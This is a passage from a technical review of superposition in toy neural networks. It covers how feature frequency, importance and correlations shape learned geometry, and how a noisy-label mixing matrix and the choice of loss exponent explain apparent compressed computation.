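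That explanation cannot account for the lower loss once every feature is represented. Guo, Liu and Gore first tried an approximation that treats all represented features alike, and it predicted no effect of ε in wide networks, contrary to their experiments. The approximation leaves out the extra room that the trained networks give to frequent features. Those features overlap less with the rest and receive less crosstalk, so they need less filtering and end up with less negative biases and slightly shorter columns. Column length still separates represented features from dropped ones, but among the represented features, the rarer ones have longer columns.

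The theory for this adjustment assumes that each pᵢ is close to the average. At ε = 0.2 the most common feature already fires about five times as often as the average one, and the theory gets the direction of each change right but overestimates its size. The split into represented and dropped features is also clear only for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2 the two groups merge even in narrow networks, and column length varies continuously from the most common feature to the rarest. There is a practical limit as well, since no probability can exceed 1. With 50 of the 10,000 features active on average, ε has to stay below 0.70. (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses power-law frequencies too, to study how loss falls with model size.)

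Unequal frequencies also affect how long training takes. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained a two-layer network to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, once with equal frequencies and once with frequencies falling as i^(−1.1), which makes the rarest feature about 950 times less common than the most common one. Their main results held in both cases, but with the power law the number of neurons responding to just one feature kept rising long after the loss had flattened. They suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss. If so, a researcher who stops training when the loss flattens will count too few represented features, and the missing ones will all be rare.

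### Crossing the two settings

An experiment cannot separate the effects of importance and frequency if both decrease together from one feature to the next. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, tested different combinations of the two, using five features in two dimensions and eight random seeds per combination.

When the most important features were also the most frequent, some of them got their own dimensions. When the most important features were the rarest, every represented feature was in superposition, whatever its importance. That makes sense if rare features are seldom active at the same time as others, because sharing a dimension then does little harm even to an important feature. Jain concludes that importance matters more than sparsity in deciding which features get their own dimension, but these results seem to conflict with that, at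 least partly.

No run represented all five features, and most represented three or four. This would be expected if the frequencies differed by more than a factor of two or three, because the pentagon collapses easily when one feature is rarer. Jain also tried 80 features in 20 dimensions and found that the matrix W had the largest overall norm when all features were equally sparse. The squared norm is a rough count of represented features, which gives about 57 in the uniform case and 25 to 44 in the uneven ones. However, the uniform figure comes from one end of a sweep over sparsity, and Jain does not report matching the average firing probability between the uniform and uneven cases, so the gap could come from overall sparsity as much as from unevenness.

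When features were equally important but differed in frequency, the network dropped the most frequent ones, the opposite of what Guo, Liu and Gore found. Jain had no explanation. One reader suggested that frequent features take up so much room that the network does better by fitting in several rarer ones instead. Another suggested that if a feature is nearly always present, the bias can stand in for it.

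The two results can both be right, since the loss formula supports both ideas provided the features were frequent enough. With a fitted bias, the loss from dropping a feature, p/3 − p²/4, is largest at p = 2/3 and then declines. Dropping a feature that is always active adds only 1/12 to the loss, the same as dropping one active a third of the time, but the always-active feature interferes three times as often. In Guo, Liu and Gore's main runs, even the most common feature fires in about one example out of 200, where the loss from dropping a feature still rises with its frequency.

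### A ranking the designer chose

When importance follows a schedule such as 0.7ⁱ, a plot of the results typically shows the top features with dimensions of their own, a middle group in superposition and a tail that the network does not represent. The order comes from the schedule, and so does much of the rest of the pattern. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, with 20 features, 5 dimensions and p = 0.05, a schedule of 0.7ⁱ gives three features their own dimensions, while eight share and nine are not represented. Repeating the calculation with 0.9ⁱ, and with the same network and inputs, results in all twenty sharing.

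Narrow networks drop some features with or without an importance schedule. Guo, Liu and Gore's narrow networks represented some features and dropped others, even though all the features were identical. If the features had been assigned declining importances, the same split would have looked like a response to importance, although the schedule would only have determined which features were dropped.

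Elhage and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They turned to two features and a map over importance and sparsity because many features change at once in a scheduled run and may interact. Giving frequency and importance separate schedules does not fully separate their effects. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) has one exponent for how often features occur and another for how strongly each counts in the target, but both decline with the same index, so the most common feature is also the most important. Changing the exponents varies the strength of each effect, but to find out which one decides a feature's place, the designer has to make some rare features important and some common ones unimportant.

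## Correlations between features

The earlier loss calculations assume that features are independent, so that two of them are both active in a fraction p² of the examples, or one in 400 at p = 0.05. If the two features always switch on together, they are both active in a fraction p of the examples, or one in 20. If they exclude each other, they are never both active. Each feature is equally frequent and important in all three cases. Correlated features are also harder to analyse, and *The Persian Rug* (2024), an analytic treatment of the toy model, leaves them as an open question.

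### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues built both extremes. The features in a correlated set switch on together, like the fur, ears and eyes of an animal, but each still takes its own random value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, a random draw decides whether anything is on at all, and if so, one feature chosen at random gets a value and the rest stay at zero. (Each feature in an anticorrelated pair therefore fires half as often as in a correlated pair with the same S.)

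They trained networks with two hidden dimensions, so that they could plot each column of W as a point in the plane:

- With two correlated pairs, the two features of a pair were at right angles.
- With two anticorrelated pairs, the two features of a pair pointed in opposite directions.
- With three correlated pairs, the six features formed a hexagon in which the two features of a pair were neighbours.

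The first two results follow from the loss. Two features that are never on together can share a dimension without error, however often each is on. If two features that are always on together pointed in opposite directions, they would interfere with each other's reconstruction every time. At right angles they don't interfere, and the network makes errors only when both pairs are on.

Six independent features do not form the hexagon, because neighbours are 60 degrees apart and a feature that fired alone would add half its value to the outputs for both of its neighbours. But when a correlated pair is on, one of its features adds to the nearest output of another pair and the other subtracts from it. This leaves half the difference between the values of the two active features, which is often small.

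A larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, made the features within each set nearly orthogonal. It had twice as many features as dimensions, but the features barely interfered when only one set was active. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if this holds in real networks, researchers could treat the features active on a restricted kind of input as if they were not in superposition.

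*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the network makes correlated features orthogonal if it can, puts them side by side if it can't, and merges them into a single direction when there is too little room for either.

### When correlated features merge

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. For two correlated features a and b, the first principal component is their sum, (a + b)/√2, and the second is their difference, (a − b)/√2. A network that can represent only one direction can keep the sum, which merges the two features, as in Gerraty's bias-free model.

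The case of two features in one dimension shows when this is worthwhile. Let each feature fire with probability p, let both be active with probability q, and let the active values be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before. Leaving out biases except for a dropped feature, the losses are:

| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Opposite directions | q/3 |
| Merged | p/3 − q/4 |
| One feature dropped | p/3 − p²/4 |

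For independent features, q = p², and merging and dropping do equally well. Any positive correlation makes merging better than dropping. Opposite directions beat merging as long as q < 4p/7, that is, when the second feature is on in less than 4/7 of the examples in which the first is on. For independent features this reduces to p < 4/7. Rare features can be quite strongly correlated and still end up as an opposite pair. At p = 0.05, merging becomes the better choice only if the features coincide more than about eleven times as often as chance. In a correlated set, q = p, which is well above the threshold, and merging adds only p/12 to the loss, a quarter of what opposite directions add.

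With more dimensions, the firing probability matters as well. Elhage and colleagues trained the network with three correlated pairs in two dimensions at different values of p and found these approximate ranges:

- up to 0.05, no pair merged
- from 0.05 to 0.15, one pair merged
- from 0.15 to 0.2, two pairs merged
- from 0.25 to 0.5, all three pairs merged
- from 0.5, the solution was closest to PCA

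The likely reason is that merging discards the difference between a pair's values whenever that pair is on, which adds an error proportional to p. Keeping all six features separate leaves less room between the pairs, and the resulting errors grow faster with p, since many of them occur only when two pairs are on at once. However, a merged pair in a single run is weak evidence, because some pairs in the earlier hexagon experiment also merged, and Elhage and colleagues attributed this to failed optimisation.

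They conclude that PCA becomes the better strategy as features become more correlated, and superposition as they become sparser. This experiment supports only the claim about sparsity. The pairs merged as p rose because the data became denser, while the correlation coefficient between the features of a pair fell from 0.74 at p = 0.05 to 0.60 at p = 0.5. The coefficient falls because the two features' values vary independently whenever the pair is on.

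### Interference that carries signal

In these experiments overlap is a cost, and the network arranges its features to limit it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that with richer correlations, overlap can improve the reconstruction. Before the bias and ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ

The first term is the feature's own contribution and the sum is the interference. If the features are independent, the interference contains no information about xᵢ, so the network can only filter it out. If they are correlated, the other features help predict xᵢ.

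A linear network shows how far this can go. Measure every feature relative to its average, which the bias can supply. The best linear network then makes P = WᵀW the projection onto the top m principal components of the data. A projection leaves any vector inside its subspace unchanged. Suppose the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together, has rank m or less. All the data then lie inside the subspace, so Px = x for every example, and rearranging gives

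Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The interference supplies exactly the part of xᵢ that the feature's own column does not, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. The squared column lengths of a projection onto m dimensions add up to m, so with n features a column supplies on average only m/n of its feature's value. With 12 features in two dimensions, the column supplies an average of one sixth and interference supplies the other five sixths.

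Natural data are only approximately low-rank, so the best linear network loses the variance outside the top m components. The resulting error can push the outputs for inactive features above zero. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false positives, so one network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

Weight decay favours the low-rank solution because it penalises large weight norms. A network that relies on filtering needs a column of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so representing all n features (d in Prieto and colleagues' notation) takes a squared weight norm of about n. The low-rank projection has a squared norm of m. With n = 10,000 features and m = 1,000 dimensions, the filtering solution has ten times the squared norm. This comparison matters only if the data are close enough to low rank for the projection to reconstruct them well,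 and a filtering network can also lower its norm by dropping features. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

They also explain why the correlated feature pairs in Elhage and colleagues' data merged instead of helping each other. Every principal component of that data carries substantial variance, so a low-rank projection discards a lot of variance and makes the two features in a pair indistinguishable.

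### Twelve features on a circle

To see both mechanisms in one setting, Prieto and colleagues generated 12 on/off features, one for each month. Each example has a random position on a yearly circle, and months closer to that position are more likely to be on. With the paper's default settings, a month has a 95% chance of being on at the position itself, 62% two months away and 0.1% six months away. About four of the 12 features are on at a time, so these data are much denser than the data that produced the pentagon.

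A linear network projects the features onto the top principal components at every hidden size m. The ReLU network changes its solution as m grows:

- For m below 6 it matches the linear network, and the overlaps between its columns reproduce the circle.
- For m from 6 to 10 it arranges the features in opposite pairs and uses the ReLU to filter their interference.
- Near m = 12 each feature gets its own dimension and the circle disappears from the weights.

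Opposite pairs need one dimension for every two features, so at least six dimensions are needed to hold all 12 this way. Pairing adds little error because the paired features are anticorrelated. At the default settings, months half a year apart are active together in about 0.5% of examples, compared with 13% for independent features of the same frequency. Data built on a figure of eight or a sphere gave a similar result. The two networks' solutions matched at two or three dimensions and differed at larger sizes.

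The correlations are the same at every m, so they don't determine the geometry by themselves. Shi and colleagues make the related point that the outcome depends on the whole distribution of the features and on the training objective.

### Words that occur together

Prieto and colleagues used text to get realistic correlations. Their Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) trains the ReLU output model on passages in which each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs and 0 if not, regardless of order or repetition. After removing common function words, they used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the vocabulary. Each passage covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, which gives about 1.6 million training examples. The researcher still knows every feature exactly, but the correlations come from the text rather than from a hand-written rule.

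Prieto and colleagues plotted the top two principal components of the columns for the months in a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions, and the columns formed a circle in calendar order. The data have the same shape, since January occurs with February and December more often than with August. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear readout recovered 98% of their variance. A linear readout of two independent features in one dimension can recover at most half.

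The network's representations of seasonal words line up with those of their months. When "Christmas" appeared alone, its output was only 0.2 instead of 1, and in 81% of the validation passages containing it, interference from words such as "December" improved the output. If all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. Words connected with the Beatles depend even more on context. The network hardly reconstructed them at all when they appeared alone, but it recovered more than half of their variance in real passages.

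The columns also formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were distinct at 200 hidden dimensions, weaker at 800, and distinct again at 800 with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight norms. Prieto and colleagues found them with three methods for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane, so one method's distortions are unlikely to explain them. Even words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance landed in sensible clusters, so a word's position can be meaningful when the network barely represents the word.

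The networks still relied heavily on filtering. In one network with 800 dimensions, 4,073 words needed a non-linear readout to reach the chosen accuracy, while a linear one was enough for the 522 most frequent words. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably did not reach that accuracy with either readout. Frequency also affected when a structure disappeared. As the hidden size grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

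The choice of passage length changes the correlations between features. With longer passages, more words are active in each example, but fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance, and a linear readout reproduces more of the network's output. Building examples from single lines could therefore lead to more filtering than building them from whole pages, even with the same text and vocabulary.

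In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle of months for word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. They assume that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Each row of the 12-by-12 table of associations is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. In the associations they measured, the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, is the strongest. Its sine and cosine give each month two coordinates that place the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

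Real text has this symmetry only approximately. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) computed the table from 17 million words of Wikipedia. Perfect symmetry would give the sine and cosine of the yearly wave equal strength, but the measured values were 2.17 and 1.59. The word "may" occurred about six times as often as the names of the other months, mostly as a verb. Keeping only the occurrences of "may" next to numbers or other months raised the match between theory and data from 0.90 to 0.96. A word is evidently an imperfect stand-in for a feature, even when the researcher knows exactly where the word occurs.

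Correlations among the months are not necessary for the circle. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months (excluding May) in the right order on a circle. The months' associations with other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the circle, but their associations with number words were not. A synthetic dataset containing only 12 correlated months would not reproduce this robustness, because removing their correlations would destroy the circle. Whether the circle in a large language model has the same origin is a separate question.

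Ivanov and colleagues call overlap incidental interference when the network packs unrelated features together to save room, and structural interference when features share a subspace because they are related. The independent-feature account covers the incidental kind. It explains the opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and how networks store thousands of unrelated rare features, but it doesn't explain why "December" is near "Christmas". Constructive interference explains the clusters and circles, but only to the extent that a few components capture most of the variation in the data.

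### Circles without correlations

Some circles arise without correlated inputs. A network that learns to add whole numbers modulo 113 arranges them on circles, although no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing two kinds of features. Presence-coding features indicate whether something is present, such as the word "cat", while value-coding features represent a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting examples by two such quantities produces a map or a circle even without superposition.

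They tested this on modular addition and on a second task, in which a network is given two of the 1,000 largest US cities and must output the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair occurs only once in the data, so the inputs are uncorrelated. The network could solve the task by learning the cities' coordinates and subtracting them. A linear readout trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others, explaining 98% of the variance.

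The network also used these quantities. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that encode them, removing over 90% of the embedding dimensions, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the map task and from 100% to 94% on addition. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 22% on the map task and 3% on addition. They suggest checking whether a shape matches which features occur together. If it does, as with the months, correlations are the likely cause. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the task itself must have produced the shape.

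### The same arrangement from different seeds

Elhage and colleagues suggested that if networks grouped features at random, researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing several networks, since the groupings would differ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how much the groupings differ. Each input in their task contains evidence for several classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes.

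They generated the inputs in three ways. Either all inputs were independent, or each input for one class switched on together with an input for a partner class, or a random phase φ set the firing probability of every class k out of K at once:

pₖ = p₀ + A cos(φ + 2πk/K)

Here p₀ is the average firing probability and A sets how far it swings, so classes with neighbouring numbers tend to be active together around a ring. For each condition they trained ten networks from different random seeds and calculated the angles between all the class directions. The similarity of two networks is the correlation between their two lists of cosines, averaged here over all 45 pairs of networks:

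| Correlation in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Two networks could learn the same shape, such as a hexagon, and still score low if they order the classes differently, because the measure compares the same labelled classes in both. Paired correlations make partners orthogonal and leave the other angles free. Partners make up 3 of the 15 pairs of classes when there are 6 classes, but only 45 of 4,005 when there are 90, which probably explains why the effect of pairing shrinks as the number of classes grows. The global correlation constrains every class and fixes their order around the ring.

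Stevinson and colleagues attribute the repetition to networks preventing interference between classes that are often active together. Prieto and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, find that features active together can overlap to their mutual benefit. The similarity scores do not show which explanation is right, since any arrangement that the data favour strongly enough will recur. The two tasks also differ. A classifier has to tell two active classes apart, while an autoencoder can use one active feature to help rebuild another.

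Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, arranged the categories similarly across seeds. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the categories became random. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which categories a network confuses, so nothing determines the order when it confuses almost none.

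### Which results need independent features

Some of the earlier results, including the limit on the features' total capacity, follow from geometry alone and hold for any data. With n columns of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, as Shi and colleagues review. Correlations change how much these overlaps affect the loss.

The threshold of 4/7 still applies in a modified form, as a limit on how often one feature is on when the other is. The analysis of inputs with one active feature does not apply to correlated sets, because such inputs never occur there. In Shi and colleagues' example, three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each is recovered perfectly when it is active alone, but three equal values cancel to a hidden vector of zero, which no readout can distinguish from an empty input. With on/off features, this cancellation happens in p³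 of the examples if the features are independent, never if they exclude each other, and every time the set is on if they are fully correlated.

The regular polygons and polyhedra also depend on the features being independent, as does the apparently random assignment of features to corners. The estimate Ē log(n/Ē) for the critical width depends on it too, because it treats the interference from many active features as unrelated contributions that add up like noise. The limit on linear networks depends on independence most directly. A linear readout from two dimensions loses at least ten features' worth of variance if 12 features are uncorrelated and vary equally, but it can lose none if their covariance has rank two.

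The usual ways of reading the weights can also give wrong answers when features are correlated. In the rank-two case with 12 equally variable features on a circle, the network reconstructs all 12 perfectly, but every column of W has length 0.41, which would normally suggest that the network had mostly dropped them. The squared norm of W gives a count of 2 represented features instead of 12. This works out to one dimension per feature, the value for a network with no superposition.

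## A model that seemed to compute in superposition, and its noisy labels

The networks described so far mostly store features and read them back. A network computes in superposition if it evaluates more non-linear functions than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions this way with 50 neurons. The main evidence was a lower loss than the network could reach by giving each neuron one function, but the low loss came from an unintended term that the architecture had added to the labels.

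### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The input has 100 features. Each is active with probability p = 0.01 and, when active, takes a value spread evenly between −1 and 1. The target for feature i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The network first writes the features into a 1,000-dimensional space along fixed random directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix E. The neurons read from this space and write back to it. A residual connection carries the embedded input past the neurons, and the network reads its outputs along the same directions:

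ŷ = Eᵀ(Ex + B ReLU(AEx))

Training adjusts only A and B, the neurons' input and output weights. The residual connection supplies roughly xᵢ, so the neurons must supply ReLU(xᵢ).

The naive solution gives each neuron one feature and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature adds nothing to the loss when its value is negative, because the ReLU is then zero. Averaged over all active values, its squared error is

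½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

The first integral runs from −1 to 1. Half of the features have this error and half have none, so the average is 1/12, or 0.0833. This loss per feature is the mean squared error divided by p, which makes results at different firing probabilities comparable.

The trained network reached about 0.06, according to a 2025 LessWrong post by Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina and colleagues. It also treated all 100 features alike, unlike a network that had dropped half of them. Each feature used several neurons, and an input of 1 gave an output of about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

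Braun and colleagues wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into components, one per mechanism. They called what they found "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than the latter should.

### How the mixing matrix enters the labels

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 100 perpendicular directions, but random directions are only nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03 in size (1/√1000), so the residual connection adds a little of every active feature to every other output. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, moved this error into the labels. The neurons have to supply the target minus whatever the residual connection already delivers:

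x + ReLU(x) − EᵀEx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The original network is therefore equivalent to a layer of 50 neurons, with no embedding or residual connection, trained on the labels y = ReLU(x) + Mx. Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix because it mixes the other features into each label. They describe the labels as noisy, but M stays fixed throughout training, so the extra term is a linear function of the input and the network can learn part of it.

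0.0833 is therefore the wrong baseline, because it assumes clean labels. With M in the labels, a naive network that ignored the mixing would have an extra error of about 99 × 0.001 × 1/3 = 0.033 per feature, for a total of about 0.116. The trained network's error was still below 0.0833.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from M in several ways:

- They trained the plain network with different mixing matrices. With M = 0 it did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. With a random M it did, and a random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly.
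- They varied σ, the standard deviation of the entries of a random M, from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell almost linearly at first, reached its lowest point near σ = 0.03 and then rose again.
- They trained a network with M in the labels and then continued training on clean labels. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

The last test addresses an alternative explanation, which the LessWrong post attributes to Braun and colleagues. The mixing may only have helped training find a good solution that would also work without the mixing. If so, the transplanted network should have kept its advantage on clean labels.

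### What the network gains from the mixing

The trained weights directly reflect M. The neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. The product of the two weight matrices, which describes the layer without its ReLUs, has entries that correlate strongly with those of M, plus a constant on the diagonal. This product looks like an approximation of I + M.

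Bhagat and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the network, but a rough calculation accounts for much of its behaviour. The calculation assumes that only one feature is active at a time and that all the input weights are non-negative, as most of them are in the trained network. For a positive input, the neurons then act linearly, and their target is (I + M)x. A layer of 50 neurons can match this target along only 50 of the 100 directions. If M = 0, all directions contribute equally to the loss, and dropping any 50 of them gives a loss of 1/12. If M is symmetric, the target along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ is scaled by 1 + λ. The network should therefore keep the directions with positive λ and drop those with negative λ, because dropping those adds less to the loss. For negative inputs, the network outputs zero and misses Mx entirely.

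For a random symmetric M, adding up these errors gives

loss ≈ (1 − 17σ + 300σ²)/12

The linear term is the gain from dropping the directions where the target is small. The quadratic term comes mostly from the mixing that the network misses on negative inputs. The minimum is about 0.063, at σ = 0.028, close to the observed 0.06 and 0.03. The same calculation gives an average output of 1.63 for an input of 1, compared with the 1.6 that Braun and colleagues measured. It leaves out some things that would raise the loss (non-negative weights cannot produce every combination of 50 directions) and others that would lower it (negative weights could capture some of the mixing on negative inputs), so the close match should not be taken too seriously. But the gain comes from a linear term that is easier to approximate with 50 neurons than the identity is, so the network can achieve it without computing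 100 ReLUs well.

Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from M alone. They factorised M into two smaller matrices, one of them non-negative, and used the non-negative one as the input weights. This network beat 0.0833 over a narrower range of σ than the trained network did, and its loss was higher. Its weights were also less sparse, so training does not find quite the same solution as the factorisation.

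### Two solutions behind one curve

The suspicion that the solution hardly depended on sparsity arose separately, because Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the firing probability used to train it. When Bhagat and colleagues tested every network across the whole range of firing probabilities, they found two different solutions.

Networks trained at p of about 0.05 or less spread each feature over several neurons and responded similarly to all features. They did well on sparse inputs and less well on dense ones. Networks trained at p of about 0.2 or more used one neuron each for about half of the features and barely responded to the rest. Their loss per feature was constant on sparse inputs and lower on dense ones. Each solution beat the naive baseline in the range where it had been trained. Plotting each network's loss only at its training value of p therefore joined the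 good parts of the two curves and hid the change of solution.

The dense solution does not compute in superposition either. When features are often active, a network can reduce its loss by outputting a constant for each feature it ignores. The average of ReLU(x) is p/4, and outputting that value for the 50 ignored features lowers the naive loss from 1/12 to 1/12 − p/32, which is 0.068 at p = 0.5. The plain network has no biases, but it can approximate one with small positive weights from all the neurons to the ignored outputs, much as Elhage and colleagues' bias-free network did. A hand-built version of this solution matched or beat the trained networks on clean, dense data. At p = 0.1 or below, no such offset improved on the naive loss.

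### Why squared error does not reward sharing

With clean labels and very sparse inputs, sharing neurons could not have brought the loss below 0.0833. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. The correct ReLU output is 1 for that feature and 0 for the others, so the 100 features have 100 perpendicular targets. The network's outputs all lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions, spanned by the output weights of its 50 neurons. For any such space, the squared errors over the 100 targets add up to at least 50. Smaller positive values scale the errors down, and a negative input need not add any error, so the average loss per feature is at least 1/12, or about 0.0833, which the naive solution already reaches.

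The limit does not apply to the ReLU output model because its ReLU comes last. Here the ReLUs are in the hidden layer and the readout is linear, so interference adds directly to the loss. The limit is no longer exact when several features are active, but at p = 0.01 only one is active on average. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with exactly one active input behaved much like those trained at p = 0.01. A loss of 0.06 was therefore a sign that the labels contained something besides ReLU(x).

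Linda and Phil reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 LessWrong post, after squared error had failed to produce superposition in one of their experiments. They considered on/off features with a linear readout and exactly one feature active. The loss was the same whether some features had their own neuron, each neuron held several features, or three features formed a triangle in two dimensions. They suspected, but did not prove, that all arrangements using every neuron have the same loss. The argument above supplies most of a proof. With T features and D neurons, the squared errors add up to at least T − D, and the best linear readout of any arrangement that uses all D dimensions reaches that minimum. Accordingly, their small training runs with squared error produced arrangements with no consistent pattern.

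The tie can break when several features are active. If two features share a neuron and one is negative, the negative one can switch the neuron off and spoil the output for the other. The naive solution has no such interactions, which is probably why training on clean labels usually produces it.

### Changing the loss exponent

A reader of the original post suggested a loss that penalizes outlying errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with such a loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that M = 0, and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. The network again had 100 features and 50 neurons without biases, but p was now 0.02. It still found the naive solution when trained with squared error, but learned all 100 features about equally well with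 the fourth power.

To see why the exponent matters, compare a single error of size 1 with the same squared error spread over n outputs, each off by 1/√n. Under an exponent q, the single error adds 1 to the loss and the spread errors add

n · (1/√n)^q = n^(1 − q/2)

At q = 2 this is 1 for every n, so squared error is the same for one large error, as when a network ignores a feature, and for many small ones, as when features share neurons. For any larger exponent, the small errors give a lower loss. With n = 100, they add 0.32 at q = 2.5 and only 0.01 at q = 4.

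Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all gave the shared solution. They measured how unevenly the error was distributed by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. This ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046 for these exponents and 0.999 for squared error. If half of the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, the ratio is exactly 1.

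The shared solution has a higher squared error than the naive one. Its outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. For outputs confined to 50 dimensions, an average slope of 0.81 implies a squared error of at least 0.115 per feature when one feature is active, compared with 0.0833 for the naive solution. A network that really did share its neurons would therefore not have beaten the naive solution, which is the test that the compressed computation model passed.

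### Binary codes

The new network's input weights cluster around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature has a positive value, the neurons in its codeword fire and the slightly negative weights keep the others off. Two random codewords of this size share fewer than one neuron on average, so the pattern of active neurons identifies the feature.

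The output weights approximately undo the encoding. They are very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse reverses a linear map as well as possible when no exact inverse exists. Because the codewords overlap so little, each output reads its feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it. The overlaps still leak some of the signal into other outputs. The network reduces this leakage by making all its outputs too small, which explains the slope of 0.81.

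Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a swap test to check whether the codeword identifies the feature. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, they placed the activations produced by one feature on the other feature's neurons. The largest output was then always the other feature's. The output weights therefore respond much more to which neurons are active than to the exact activation values.

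They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, another for all the rest, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while the naive solution had about 28 times. The particular codewords did not matter much. Designed codes with five neurons per feature, equal use of every neuron and as little overlap as possible gave 1.12 times the trained loss, and random codes whose overlaps had not been reduced gave 1.90 times. The remaining gap comes from differences among individual weights, which are only partly explained. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, but the weights also vary when all neurons are used equally.

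Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), a separate group, also found an effect of the exponent. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, they trained 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons and measured the crosstalk that remains under the best possible linear readout. With squared error, the crosstalk was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, and with the fourth power it was almost exactly at the minimum. They note that random codes reach the minimum too, so this is evidence that every feature can be read out, but not that training found a specially efficient arrangement. The designed codes suggest much the same about the codewords.

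Binary codes also arise without the fourth power. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer ReLU network to assign equal probability to a few active tokens out of a large vocabulary, using a loss that compares probability distributions. Each token again got a sparse set of neurons. The network seems to work approximately like a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by switching on several bits for each member. An item counts as present if all its bits are on, so the filter never misses a member but occasionally counts a non-member as present. The trained network made the same kind of false positive on rare inputs.

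### Computing the AND of every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, used a different task to make a network share neurons. The task, from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), is to output the AND of every pair of m on/off inputs. With m = 100 there are 4,950 pairs, and Newgas usually gave the network 1,000 neurons. The inputs go straight to the neurons and the labels are the exact ANDs, so no mixing matrix can arise.

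Each example had exactly three active inputs, so both inputs in a given pair were active in only about 0.06% of examples, and a network that always output zero would almost always be right. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with no active input, one active input and two active inputs contributed equally. An error on a fully active pair counted about 1,500 times as much as one on a fully inactive pair. This weighting probably explains why ordinary squared error was enough here, since the weighting reduces the effect of small errors on the many inactive outputs, much as a higher exponent does.

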